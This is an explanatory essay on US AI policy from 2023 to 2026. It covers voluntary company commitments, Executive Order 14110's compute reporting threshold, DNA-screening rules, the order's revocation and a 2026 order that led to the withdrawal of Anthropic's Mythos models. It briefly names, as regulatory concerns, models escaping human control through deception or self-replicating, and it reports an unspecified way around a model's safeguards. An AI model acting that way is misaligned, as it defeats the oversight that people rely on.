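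She was also skeptical of controlling the models themselves, because software is much harder to contain than nuclear material. She preferred to start with harmful uses, many of which were already illegal, and to look for several places to intervene. OSTP and the White House Gender Policy Council took this approach in 2024, when they publicly called on companies to act against sexual images made or shared without consent. Her office's role in this effort is clear, unlike its role in the 2023 commitments. The two offices asked payment companies to refuse business from people who sold such images, and they also addressed online platforms and device makers.

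### Did the companies keep their promises?

Critics called the commitments toothless because they were not legally binding, they carried no penalties, and nobody had the job of checking them. Much of the wording was also vague, so a company could promise to "protect children" without anyone knowing what would count as failure. Administration officials replied that this was what they could get in a month, and presented the commitments as a bridge to the executive order and legislation. Prabhakar did not claim much for them either. She told the AP that market pressure limits what companies will do "with every good intention in the world", and that government had to do its part.

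The best test of both positions so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

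The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The July 2023 signers averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Results also varied greatly by commitment:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
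|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Information sharing | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | None, or Palantir |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Watermarks and records of origin | 92% | 14 of the 16 |
| Public reporting | 64% | Anthropic |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Google |
| Help with society's challenges | 35% | None |

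The two figures for model weights differ only because the paper's text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while its tables give Palantir full marks. The security score is very low either way. The watermarking score is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent.

A company could score low without breaking its commitments. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required publication, so a company could protect its model weights well and still score zero because it did not publish how. Some secrecy about security is sensible. For indicators about a particular model, the study scored the company's flagship. However, some signers mostly do not develop models, and a flagship no stronger than the best models of July 2023 would fall outside the commitments' original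 scope.

The results support the complaint about vagueness. Wang and colleagues say ambiguous wording was a core reason their two scorers disagreed on nearly a quarter of the items. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The lack of any way to check compliance was just as serious, since more than a year after the companies signed, outsiders still could not tell whether they had kept many of their promises.

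The defenders have a good case that the voluntary approach was fast. The White House got commitments from seven companies less than three months after the May meeting, and the executive order built on them in October. There is less reason to think the pledges changed what companies did. The researchers suspect the first signers scored well because their practices already fit the commitments. The six top scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, which may have influenced them as much as the White House did.

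Wang and colleagues recommend precise promises tailored to each company's business, and a public progress report after, for example, six months. They find some of this in the separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse that the White House obtained later in 2024, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

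## Executive Order 14110, its revocation and what followed, 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first AI companies made their voluntary commitments. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers Congress has already granted them and cannot create new ones, so most of this order set tasks for the government, and only a few provisions placed duties on companies.

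### What the order asked of agencies and companies

The full text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages and sets deadlines of between 30 and 540 days. The main tasks included:

- Commerce Department, mostly through NIST: guidance within 270 days on red-teaming and on developing generative AI securely.
- Energy Department: a plan within 270 days for tools to test whether a model's output could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or attack infrastructure.
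- Department of Homeland Security: an evaluation within 180 days of how people could misuse AI to make such weapons.
- Labor Department: principles for employers within 180 days on limiting AI's harm to workers.
- Department of Health and Human Services: a program within a year to track clinical errors caused by AI.
- Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run: rules within 150 days for the government's own use of AI.

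OMB's rules, issued in March 2024, were among the order's most forceful results. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer. Where AI affected people's rights or safety, the agency had to follow minimum practices, such as testing for discrimination, telling people about the AI and letting them appeal to a human. The order took some of these practices from Alondra Nelson's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and OMB's rules made them mandatory for federal agencies.

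The order could only encourage independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to act. Companies' main duty was to report on their largest models and computing clusters. The Commerce Department also had to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

### The reporting rule, step by step

The rule was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense and collect information from it. Commerce had 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. These tasks included helping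 non-experts build biological and other weapons, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model that met this definition was covered even if it had safeguards.

Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order used this measure, called training compute, because nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do.

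Developers can estimate the total in advance. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 15 × 10¹² tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just below the reporting threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. With 17 × 10¹² tokens, the total would have been 1.02 × 10²⁶ and the rule would have applied, though the two models might be almost equally capable.

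The threshold for biology models was a thousand times lower. A model with 20 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 830 billion tokens. The lower threshold partly closed the gap that the July commitments had left for specialized biology models.

A company above the line had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
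- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers. Until NIST published guidance, this meant any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to affect the world, and self-replication.

Owners of computing clusters theoretically capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and capacity. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. The order did not give the government power to reject a model or delay its release.

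### What Prabhakar's office had to deliver

The most substantial task the order gave OSTP's director concerned synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely buy custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could buy pieces of a dangerous virus the same way. Suppliers can guard against this by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Prabhakar had 180 days to establish a framework to encourage this screening, with criteria for identifying dangerous sequences, standard screening methods and a process for reporting suspicious orders.

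Agencies that fund life-sciences research had a further 180 days to require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. The order did not compel any supplier to screen. NIST would develop technical standards with the industry, and Homeland Security would stress-test the screening.

OSTP published the framework in April 2024. It asked suppliers to look for dangerous stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and to reduce that length to 50 by October 2026. It did not stop customers without federal funding from using suppliers that did not screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework, but kept the goal of screening and the link to research funding.

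Prabhakar shared most of her other tasks. She was vice chair of a council on agencies' use of AI, under OMB's director, and worked with OMB on the rules for that use. She and OMB had 45 days to decide where the government most needed AI experts. The science council she co-chaired had to report on AI in research. She was also one of 28 named members of a new White House AI Council under Bruce Reed.

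In July 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every task due in the order's first 270 days and had hired more than 200 people for AI-related jobs. The agencies reported these results themselves, and publishing guidance on time does not show that the guidance made anyone safer.

### Why she wanted a broad order

In the Levy interview that Ben's Bites reprinted, Prabhakar called the order "extremely broad, bulky, large" and said this was deliberate. Fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and security threats would affect different people at different times, so no single measure could deal with them all. Some problems, such as intellectual property disputes, had no clear answer in existing law.

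Levy asked whether the strategy was to impose rules on the government and hope companies would adopt them for all their customers. Prabhakar said government rules could help set a general practice, but existing law mattered too. Companies could use AI in hiring or lending, she said, but "it doesn't get you off the hook" for discrimination.

She gave examples at her last public event in office, covered in GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (2025). Banks that used algorithms to assess loans had to explain why they turned an applicant down. Health care providers had to check that diagnostic AI did not discriminate against patients. A new Federal Trade Commission rule prohibited using AI to impersonate a business or government agency.

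This approach fits her view that a model's safety depends on its use. She told Hendrix (2024), in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar*, that using a language model to give medical advice raises a completely different question from using one to think up new forms of poetry. The argument works well for discrimination, where a regulator can examine a particular decision. The reporting rule was meant for dangers such as a model that could help someone make a weapon, where the argument is weaker because the harm may come before any regulator knows about the use.

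She also said the order had helped bring the European Union's AI Act somewhat closer to American policy. She did not name a provision that had changed as a result.

### The case for public AI research

Researchers outside the big companies lacked the computing power and data to study or build advanced models. The order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of both. By July 2024 more than 80 research teams had received access. Prabhakar wanted Congress to go much further and supported a proposal for about $3 billion. When Levy said this was tiny compared with the investment in a company like OpenAI, Prabhakar agreed that leading models were expensive and said that government had "got to do more".

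On 13 June 2024 Prabhakar hosted AI Aspirations, a Washington conference on seven public goals for AI. The head of the Energy Department's advanced research agency spoke about using AI to improve the electricity grid, and OMB's director spoke about making Medicare, student loans and disaster relief easier to deal with. Prabhakar told Hendrix that many such goals, in health, weather forecasting and new materials, needed models trained on specialized data from clinics, laboratories or weather sensors, and that companies would not pursue all of them because the market would not reward them. Her argument did not depend on the government building a rival to ChatGPT.

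The plan had little new funding. Prabhakar said that NIST needed far more money for its AI work and that Congress had just cut federal research spending significantly. The NAIRR pilot could give scientists access to tools, but it would give the government little influence over companies that were spending so much more.

### The main objections

Congress passed the Defense Production Act to keep the country supplied for defense, and critics doubted that it covered safety reports on commercial software. Supporters replied that the act lets the government collect information from industry, and that the order's reporting requirement did only that. This is a good defense of reporting, but it would not have justified a ban or a licensing requirement. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule, and no court settled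 whether the act covered such reports.

One technical objection to the threshold was that compute measures the effort that goes into a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. Better methods let developers get the same abilities from less training, and some models improve by doing more computation when they answer. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a test of dangerous capabilities a sturdier basis for reviewing models. But a developer can calculate compute before training begins, while a capability test needs a model to examine. Although compute is a poor measure of whether a model is safe, it is useful for deciding whom to ask for information, and the order used it only for that. The order also allowed the Commerce Department to change the threshold.

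Trump and his allies argued that rules like these would slow American innovation. The reporting rule was weak support for that argument, since it applied only to companies that could afford enormous training runs or computing clusters. Outside estimates put the computing power used to train GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, at about a fifth of the reporting threshold. The order's other tasks could have led to heavier regulation later, but most produced guidance, studies or rules for the government itself.

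Other critics thought the order required too little of companies. It set no safety standard that models had to meet, and a company could report an alarming test result and still release the model. Much of this was unavoidable without a new law, and Prabhakar kept asking Congress for legislation. Without a law, the next president could also revoke the order without Congress's approval.

### What ended and what survived

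Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to undo whatever conflicted with his policy. The duty to report large models ended, along with the White House AI Council and any unfinished tasks. But revoking the order did not erase work that agencies had already completed, and several parts continued in some form:

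- Model testing: Prabhakar told Hendrix that the order had instructed NIST to start an AI Safety Institute. The text does not mention one, but Commerce created it to do the testing work that the order gave NIST. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily submitted models for testing before release since 2024, and other leading developers have since joined them.
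- Government use: OMB replaced its rules in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers and minimum practices for high-impact uses.
- Public research: the National Science Foundation continued the NAIRR pilot.
- The compute threshold: California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations.

### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration turned its attention back to frontier models after Anthropic's Mythos, launched in April 2026, caused concern in Washington. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

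The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government early access and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model next. The president's science adviser is only consulted.

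PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this framework as closely mirroring the requirement that Trump had revoked. On paper, the two orders differ in most respects:

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Above a published level of training compute | Above a classified level of cyber capability |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and tests | Access to the model itself |
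| When | From the planning of training onward | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Can the government block a release? | No | No; the text disclaims any licensing requirement |

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the episode chaotic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision was apparently triggered by a warning from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards. It criticizes the decision as arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

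The legal basis was also weak. The Harvard Law Review points out that export rules restrict releasing controlled information to foreigners, but a model's future answers do not yet exist. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights themselves on the control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models at first to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation had predicted that the voluntary program would amount to compulsory approval, and in *What Should Be Done* (2026) it concluded that its prediction had been correct. The liberal Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing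 System for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. According to Just Security, courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing system that no law authorized. Informal pressure is harder to challenge because, when a company agrees to a request, there is no formal order for a court to strike down.

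Biden's rule was compulsory but mild, and any developer could tell from a published numerical threshold whether it applied. The 2026 system is officially voluntary, but it has kept models from the public under criteria that outsiders cannot see. It has the advantage of examining the models themselves. Still, the experience weakens the claim that Biden's order was unusually burdensome. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cites a Politico report that some people in the industry had begun to yearn for Biden-style regulation.

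### What Prabhakar has argued since leaving office

Prabhakar criticized the action against Anthropic in an August 2026 podcast, Alchemist Accelerator's *How Public R&D Powers AI & Breakthrough Innovation with Arati Prabhakar* (2026). She said that telling a company to pull a model it had just released was "not a rational way to try to build an industry", and that slow product-liability lawsuits were also a terrible way to settle how to manage AI. She wanted ground rules that companies could know before they built something and that did not vary from state to state.

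She blamed the industry too, saying it had called for good regulation while doing everything possible to prevent any. That is too sweeping, since Anthropic endorsed California's law in 2025. She did not say what the ground rules should contain, including whether they should have a reporting threshold like the one in Biden's order.

The podcast's host worried that technology leaders were failing to communicate AI's value. Prabhakar replied that this was not "a marketing problem". People in towns that had lost their factories to automation and foreign competition had received little help, and they were now hearing that AI would take more jobs. She thought they were rational to conclude that AI might not work out for them.

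Her main argument is still that companies will not deliver AI's largest public benefits by themselves. She cited a study in which AI raised the productivity of customer-service workers by about 14 percent, and said the result would please a chief financial officer but left her "pretty bored". She wanted new drugs in months, better results for schoolchildren and more accurate weather forecasts, which she said all required public investment. She had named the same three goals at a Harvard Kennedy School forum after she left office, and said that the public sector was missing an active role in AI and also had to manage its harms.

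The Trump administration has accepted part of this case. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). But overall federal funding for science was due to fall in 2027, and Prabhakar's goals depend on more than AI. In the podcast she warned that the government was cutting off the public data that weather models need.
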